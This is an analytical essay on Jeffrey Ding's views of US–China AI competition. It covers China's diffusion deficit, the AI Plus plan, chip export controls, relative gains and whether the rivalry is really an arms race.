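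The United States therefore also has a deficit by this method, of 15 places compared with China's 33. Average ranks are a crude measure, because a drop of ten places may reflect a large difference in performance or a tiny one. Sorting the indicators into groups also requires judgment. Ding accepts that innovation and diffusion overlap, since the country that invents a technology often gets a head start in using it.

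Ding also noted that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots and smart sensors. China ranked 83rd on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. That ranking dates from 2017, but Ding was still using it in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024). On AI specifically, he counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 29 in China and 159 in the United States in 2020–2021. He treated this as a minimum standard for training ordinary AI engineers, but it measures research, and it gives a university with one such author the same weight as one with a hundred.

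The Soviet Union is Ding's main historical example. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country, and American officials worried that it was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. One study of technological progress in nine fields ranked the Soviet Union first among the countries it compared for pioneering innovations, but last for putting them to use across the economy. In 1969 the CIA concluded that average Soviet technology did not match that of the United States or Western Europe in any major branch of industry. Soviet productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, and forecasts that the country would become a technological superpower proved wrong.

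In the 2025 Future of Life Institute interview, Ding traced the same pattern back to the industrial revolutions. France had great inventors, he said, but Britain had more people who learned applied mechanics at night classes and could install machinery in many industries. Later, Germany won the Nobel Prizes in chemistry while the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In both cases the country where skills were more widespread grew faster, and its economic leadership eventually brought military and political power. Ding limits the argument to this long-run route, and he told the commission that innovation may matter more for prestige, supply chains and military power.

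Ding gives two main reasons for China's deficit. The first is that poorer countries generally adopt technology more slowly, so high-speed rail and mobile payments are exceptions, not signs of a general talent for diffusion. The second is central control, because Ding thinks new technology spreads best when many firms and localities can decide for themselves how to use it. The second explanation is harder to test because China is both poorer and more centralised than the United States, so comparing the two countries can't separate the effects. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding also cites regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people.

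AI might also spread differently from electricity or machine tools. Gus Docker, who interviewed Ding in 2025, pointed out that a company can offer a new model to customers everywhere at once, without building factories or power lines. Ding agreed that this favours faster diffusion. But he cited research on rich countries which found that leading firms abroad now adopt innovations sooner than they used to, while the innovations take longer to spread from those firms to the rest of their economies. AI systems can now write much of the software that connects them to a business. If that continues, a shortage of AI engineers will hold China back less than one would expect from Ding's count of universities.

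### AI Plus as a test

The Chinese government has set itself much the same problem. On 26 August 2025 the State Council published its plan for "AI Plus", an initiative to combine AI with sectors such as manufacturing and health care. Sheehan explains in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the plan concentrates on applications and pays relatively little attention to frontier models. It calls for a "penetration rate" of AI devices, agents and applications above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030.

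It is unclear what those percentages measure. A phone with a built-in assistant might count as much as a factory that has reorganised production around AI, so China could reach 70 per cent and still have a diffusion deficit. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks the exact targets matter less than the signal to officials that they will be rewarded for doing something about AI, which companies and investors then follow. He saw this work after the 2017 plan, when local governments had money to spend and a wave of startups appeared.

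Money is now much tighter. Government revenue has fallen from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent in 2025, largely because local governments earn less from selling land. Private investment in Chinese AI companies peaked at about $25 billion in 2021 and fell to $8.6 billion in 2024. In 2025 it had reached $5.7 billion by early September, while the rest of the world had roughly $100 billion. China's share of the total was therefore about 5 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for 2017 in Ding's index. The two percentages come from different data providers, but the difference is far too big for that to explain it.

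Sheehan also expects AI to be harder for businesses to adopt than the apps of the 2010s. A restaurant could easily start taking orders through WeChat, but a manufacturer has to change how it works to use AI, which requires skilled staff or help from a specialised startup. The government can mobilise state-owned companies most easily, but they are not known for adopting new technology quickly. Many rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025, and a few months later ChinAI described the results as "shallow, narrow, and slow".

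There is a reasonable case on the other side. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Guangdong province are in better financial shape than most of the country and have the AI startups and many of the factories. If these places can show that AI pays, private companies elsewhere may copy them without subsidies. Investment may also recover, because a crackdown on technology companies and the Covid lockdowns of 2022 had depressed it. Sinification's *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question* translates a Chinese argument that scaling up is the country's natural advantage. According to this argument, China doesn't need to make the original breakthroughs because it has a huge market and complete industrial supply chains, and the government can create demand by having its own departments and companies buy AI.

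This is almost the reverse of Ding's view, mostly because he expects central control to slow diffusion, while the Chinese argument is that state demand speeds it up. High-speed rail supports the Chinese argument, but it is a single-purpose technology that the government could plan and pay for. AI has to suit thousands of different businesses, so Ding's reasoning seems stronger there.

Singer warns in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that if the plan succeeds, fast adoption could remove jobs for graduates faster than the government can respond. In its plan, the State Council asks for assessments of the risks to employment, and officials who fear unrest may slow the rollout.

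### Models, chips and adoption today

China has gained the most ground in models. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, judged in July 2025 that China was closing in on the United States in both models and applications. Singer reports that leading Silicon Valley companies use Alibaba's Qwen and that Kimi, from the startup Moonshot, competes with top American models on benchmarks. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. This lag bears on Ding's research and algorithms driver and on innovation capacity. It can't be converted into a share of world capability, but it is hard to reconcile with a research score less than half America's.

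The hardware gap has lasted longer. Ding said in 2025 that the United States was rich in computing power while China was "compute-constrained", partly because of American export controls since October 2022 and partly because China has no chip designer like Nvidia. DeepSeek's chief executive has called access to chips one of the company's biggest bottlenecks. Chinese developers have responded with smaller, more efficient models. DeepSeek, for instance, uses a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each piece of text. Such models need fewer chips to train and run, so the shortage has held back Chinese models less than Ding's hardware score of 0.13 of the American level would suggest.

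The shortage also affects diffusion, since a company needs chips every time a customer uses its model. MERICS found that hardware problems still hindered wider deployment in China, even though local adoption of language models was high. High adoption is compatible with ChinAI's "shallow, narrow, and slow", because many organisations can use a chatbot without changing much about their work.

Newer composite indices don't settle how large the overall gap is. Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, score the United States at 68.1, ahead of China, across seven areas that include government policy and social impact. They measure each country against fixed benchmarks, while Ding's index measures each country's share of the world total, so the 68.1 can't be compared with the 33 in Ding's index.

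Ding would choose productivity as a single indicator, which captures how well an economy uses AI and not just how many people have tried it. But productivity responds slowly. He told Docker that during the computer revolution, economists saw computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and that the gains appeared only after companies had retrained their staff and reorganised. The 2027 deadline for the penetration targets will therefore pass well before anyone can tell from productivity whether China has closed its diffusion deficit.

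## Whether the competition is an arms race

If a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first, "arms race" is a poor name for what the United States and China are doing. Ding argued this in the Future of Life Institute episode, when Perry offered the arms race itself as a fifth myth. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An arms race is a contest to build more of some discrete weapon that both sides can count. Ding's examples were Cold War missiles and the steam-powered ironclad warships of Britain and France in the nineteenth century.
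2. AI is not a discrete thing that one country can have more of.
3. The competition is therefore over who can best absorb AI advances from abroad, spread them through the economy, and adopt them sustainably "without sacrificing core values".

The first two steps show only that "arms race" is the wrong term. The third needs support from Ding's historical research. In his doctoral thesis, *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers* (2021), Ding tested two explanations of how new technology changes the balance of power. In the usual one, a country rises by dominating innovation in a few fast-growing industries and collecting monopoly profits, which would make it worth racing to be first. In the other, a country rises through diffusion, the spread of new technology across its economy. Ding found that diffusion explained more, both in the industrial revolutions and in Japan's later challenge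 to the United States in information technology.

Ding restated the case in his 2025 Future of Life Institute interview. He said people wrongly assume that AI weapons will be "discrete, countable, bomb-like technologies". He granted that countries want to be ahead in AI, but he expected it to spread through many military systems and commercial products, so nobody could find a "missile gap" by counting. He preferred to compare AI with electricity, which changed economies and armed forces gradually and gave no country a sudden victory.

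### Counting, reacting and cutting corners

Ding's second premise is too simple, because some of what AI depends on is easy to count. In Brookings' podcast discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), R. David Edelman of MIT, a former White House official, said that people now measure data centres by the megawatts of power going into them. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, cited estimates that American companies would spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing equipment in 2027. Still, chips are only an input, like the steel used to build ships. Two countries with the same number of chips can build models of different quality, and most of the chips will serve civilian customers.

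Ding's definition is also narrower than necessary. An arms race could be any build-up in which each side builds because the other does, even if no one can count the results. Ding's 2018 report contains evidence for a race in this broader sense. In 2014 the US Defense Department announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology. Chinese defence analysts followed it closely, and the Chinese military revised its modernisation plans to invest more in AI. Ding thought it reasonable to hypothesise that China saw AI strategy partly as a bilateral competition. He also suggested that American strategy had partly inspired the 2017 plan, but warned that this might be "mirror-imaging", the mistake of assuming that another government interprets events as one's own would.

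Americans have reacted to China too, first with the 5G memo and later with export controls on chips. Edelman wonders whether American restrictions and statements became a self-fulfilling prophecy by strengthening economic nationalists in Beijing, but admits that nobody may ever know. China set up its national chip fund years before the controls, so the United States can't have created the ambition, though it may have helped increase its funding.

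The alignment concern is that developers may skip safety work if they expect a large reward for being first. This could happen without a countable weapon or even a second country, and Chan describes such a race among American laboratories trying to reach AGI. Ding's objection to the term "arms race" doesn't address this concern. His doubts about whether a small lead could become decisive are more relevant, because a developer has less reason to cut corners if its rivals will soon catch up.

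### Whether a small lead could become decisive

In 2025 Gus Docker asked Ding about a scenario in which a country slightly ahead uses AI to improve AI and extends its lead over everyone else. Ding thought it "fairly unlikely". Inventors in several countries had built the first electric generators at about the same time, and he expected AI breakthroughs to be similarly hard to monopolise. He said that even a data centre full of artificial geniuses would produce only ideas, which companies would then have to turn into useful products.

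Ding also favoured the researcher Eric Drexler's forecast of "comprehensive AI services", in which different firms and countries develop many highly capable systems, each for a narrow task, rather than a single agent that does everything. Docker objected that chatbots were already becoming more general, and they have continued to do so since. Ding stressed that he was not a technical expert, called all such forecasts speculation and supported preparing for the worst cases.

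How much a small lead matters depends partly on how fast AI improves. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), the evaluator METR measured progress by time horizon, the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and that figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has sped up since the paper was published.

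If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, a developer six months behind has models that can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. If the doubling time were halved, the same lag would mean tasks less than a third as long. But the ratio stays the same as long as the lag and the doubling time do. The leader's relative lead keeps growing only if its own progress keeps accelerating and its rivals' doesn't, and a trend in the best models can't show whether that will happen.

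Ding said that well-informed people in Washington worry less about self-improving AI than about one country automating its cyberattacks well enough to disable another completely. He offered Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a counterexample. The most important systems are "air-gapped", or physically separate from outside networks, so an attacker needs someone on site to plug in a USB drive. Stuxnet's creators also built a replica of the centrifuge site. Ding cited the scholar Rebecca Slayton as saying that writing the software was a very small part of the cost.

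Ding added that AI should eventually help defenders more than attackers, since defenders can use it to find and close every hole. Edelman sees a potentially major advantage for defence. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it, and Edelman notes that many systems have no skilled full-time expert in charge of their security. Many valuable targets, such as company networks, also aren't air-gapped. Stuxnet is good evidence that cyberattacks won't disable a whole country at once, but weaker evidence that a temporary lead would do little harm.

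Ding said that *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, closely matched his own view. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They think AI will take decades to transform the economy, and they are sceptical of a sudden leap to superintelligence. That slow pace seems right for the economy, where millions of businesses have to change how they work. But an intelligence agency can adopt a hacking tool without waiting for those businesses, so slow diffusion gives much less protection against a narrow military lead.

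### Relative gains

People who see a race between two countries also judge deals by relative gains (what their country gets compared with others) rather than absolute gains (what it gets). Ding imagined an AI project that would bring China 10 "arbitrary points" and Germany 8. Germany should accept, he said, because it cares about its economy, its citizens' health and its place in Europe, and because Britain or another country would otherwise "swoop in". He then imagined a project that would use AI to discover proteins and save many people from cancer, with 10 points for China and 8 for the United States. American policymakers who care only about their lead over China might refuse.

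Ding gave no scoring rule, but a simple one illustrates the argument. Suppose joining would gain the United States 8 and China 10, and the United States scores its own gain minus China's. Joining gives 8 − 10 = −2 and refusing gives 0, so it refuses. Now suppose a third state would take America's place if it refused, and would also gain 8. If each state scores its own gain minus the average of the others', joining gives the United States 8 − (10 + 0)/2 = +3 and refusing gives 0 − (10 + 8)/2 = −9, so it joins.

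| The United States compares itself with | It joins | It refuses and the third state replaces it | It refuses and nobody replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China only | −2 | −10 | 0 |
| The average of China and the third state | +3 | −9 | 0 |

If a replacement would take its place, the United States should join even if it compares itself only with China, because −2 is better than −10. Without a replacement, the answer depends on how much China matters in the comparison. If China's gain has weight *w* and the third state's has weight 1 − *w*, joining is worth 8 − 10*w*, so the United States should refuse if *w* is above 0.8.

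Ding credited the idea to his unnamed supervisor. This was probably Duncan Snidal, whose Social Trends Institute biography describes him as a professor of international relations at Oxford who works on international cooperation. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Snidal showed with a formal model that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but matters less as more states compete. This concern also matters much less when the states weren't already in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

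The argument was aimed at realists, who think that fear of others' gains often prevents cooperation. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Joseph Grieco replied for the realists that Snidal had avoided their arguments through his choice of assumptions. Snidal answered with another proof that the effect of numbers didn't depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked.

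Snidal allowed that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states are far more important than the rest. Frontier AI in 2026 looks like such a case. Ding was right that Americans forget Europe and Japan, and he admitted that he and Perry had mostly done the same. His argument is strong for cancer research, where many capable partners are available, but much weaker for technologies that only one or two countries can supply.

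### Export controls on chips

Advanced chips are the clearest example. No Chinese products match Nvidia's, and only the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If the United States and its allies refuse to sell, China can't buy from anyone else.

The Biden administration introduced broad export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a *WIRED* report that traces the key work on them to a few officials. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ding later worked. So people worried about an AI catastrophe helped write one of the main policies in the US–China contest.

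Chan thinks the controls are working in the short term. They make it harder for Chinese laboratories to train models as large as American ones, and he thinks an American lead matters in a few areas, such as cyber capabilities. In the longer term, the controls have pushed China to try to reproduce almost the whole international chip industry at home, from lithography and chemicals to design software, which he believes no country has ever done. Huawei is also linking larger numbers of weaker chips. Chan doubts that Huawei's individual chips will ever match Nvidia's, but thinks Chinese chips could become good enough to run models for many users.

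The controls could therefore create the Chinese replacement that is now missing. Whether they are worthwhile depends largely on timing. Someone who expects decisive AI systems within a few years can accept a stronger Chinese chip industry later in exchange for a delay now. Ding doesn't expect such systems, so he sees little benefit in that trade. CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025) summarises his advice as "running fast" instead of restricting China's access. He would focus on training more AI engineers and helping small and medium-sized companies use AI. However, a government could do this and keep the chip controls, so his case for diffusion isn't a reason to drop them.

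US policy hasn't consistently followed the security argument either. In August 2025 the government required Nvidia and AMD to pay it 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chips sold to China in return for export licences. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Divergence without divorce*, an opinion article in the state-run *China Daily*, complained that the policy put revenue ahead of managing risk. The outlet has an obvious interest, but the complaint is fair, because taking a share of the revenue doesn't reduce any security risk the chips pose.

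### Google, Microsoft and Chinese researchers

Ding connected the race narrative with techno-nationalism, the assumption that technology stays within national borders and that states are the most important actors in it. Techno-globalism is the assumption that people, ideas and companies carry technology across borders. Ding thought both were right some of the time. In the blurb for his talk *Bringing techno-globalism back*, he rejects the "end of geography" version of techno-globalism as an easy target and defends a "romantically realist" version.

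A techno-globalist could cite plenty of cross-border exchange. Chan said that many American developers are fans of Chinese models, while Chinese developers love using Anthropic's Claude. Edelman had heard privately from American companies that are uncomfortable running Chinese open models but do so because the models cost 5 per cent as much. *U.S.-China economic interdependence has not declined — it has standardized!* (Ding, 2025) challenged the view that the two countries' technology sectors are separating. But governments and companies can interrupt some of these exchanges. Anthropic has begun to tighten access to its models, and Edelman reported that European leaders fear an American cut-off.

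The sharpest dispute in the 2019 episode concerned Peter Thiel, the technology investor, who had just published an op-ed attacking Google's work in China. Perry said Thiel had recently portrayed AI as a military weapon, Chinese employees at Google as possible spies, and Google as actively helping China's military AI. Ding was puzzled because Thiel had helped found OpenAI and funded organisations that worry about AGI races.

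Ding's main reply was that Thiel misunderstood where American military strength comes from. Military research once produced civilian technology, but now the armed forces depend more on commercial innovation. Google's Chinese laboratory helped the company innovate. Programmers all over China wanted to use Google's tools, such as the machine learning software TensorFlow. American immigration rules kept out many skilled people, so the company had to go abroad to find them. Foreign laboratories also helped American firms learn about inventions from elsewhere.

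Ding supported this with his research on Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, Microsoft's second-biggest laboratory. Its fellowship programme gives doctoral students at Chinese universities a full scholarship and a summer internship. He tracked what the fellows did afterwards and found that many moved to the United States or joined the laboratory in Beijing. Those who moved also went to companies such as Facebook and Snapchat, so other American firms benefited from Microsoft's programme.

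Thiel's side has some good answers. If commercial innovation strengthens the American military, an American laboratory in Beijing might strengthen the Chinese one in the same way, and in his 2018 report Ding called civil-military integration a critical factor to watch. Ding gave Perry no percentages. He also couldn't say how many fellows would have gone to America without the programme, and career histories don't show whether anyone was spying. In 2025 he described the flow as going both ways, with many fellows staying in China to start companies. He also suspected that many of DeepSeek's researchers had once worked at American firms' Chinese offices, though he hadn't checked. His evidence shows that the United States would lose talent if such laboratories closed, but not which country gains more from them.

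### Healthier competition

Perry ended by asking what healthy competition would look like. Ding said he had "zero credibility" on the question but offered two ideas. The first was to look at market structure. If high costs leave room for only a few companies, as they might with self-driving cars, governments will want one of them to be theirs and may start to race. Machine translation could instead become a cheap commodity that nobody needs to fight over. In markets with few companies, countries might make sure that each major power has at least one, or use global competition policy so that many firms from different countries can stay in business.

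Frontier AI fits the concentrated type because few companies can afford to train a frontier model, which Edelman said costs $5 billion to $10 billion. By Ding's own test, we should therefore expect the racing behaviour that he thinks people exaggerate. The US and China both already have leading developers, and this hasn't calmed either country. Cheap open models reduce the pressure to race, because governments have less reason to fight over something that anyone can download.

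Ding's other idea was technical standards. He agreed with Perry that they could serve as a "starter pack" for the harder problems of AGI. Some Chinese white papers had proposed ranking autonomous systems by intelligence, with a car above a smart speaker, for instance. Ding thought this could help people track progress and notice sudden jumps. He also supported efforts to regulate autonomous weapons. Edelman's 2026 proposal was more urgent. He fears that a conventional incident, such as the loss of a plane to an air defence system that uses AI, could turn into a war before either side understands what happened. He wants the two governments to hold the kind of long, difficult talks that Washington and Moscow held about nuclear accidents.

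American officials still talk about winning. In clips that Brookings played in June 2026, President Trump said the country was "leading China by a lot", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said it "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Ryan Hass, the host, noted that the administration often uses the race to justify producing more energy and limiting regulation of AI companies. Edelman thinks the race is a more genuine motive in China than in the United States, where it is more of an after-the-fact justification.

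Beijing's public language is different. The Loop's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* contrasts American policy in July 2025, which stressed technological supremacy, with a Chinese initiative days later that called for international cooperation and multilateral standards. In China Focus' *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*, the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao says that China used to resist defining the relationship by competition, but that its view has changed considerably. Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", with a government that mainly wants AI in factories, hospitals and public services, which is much closer to Ding's third step than to Burgum's arms race.
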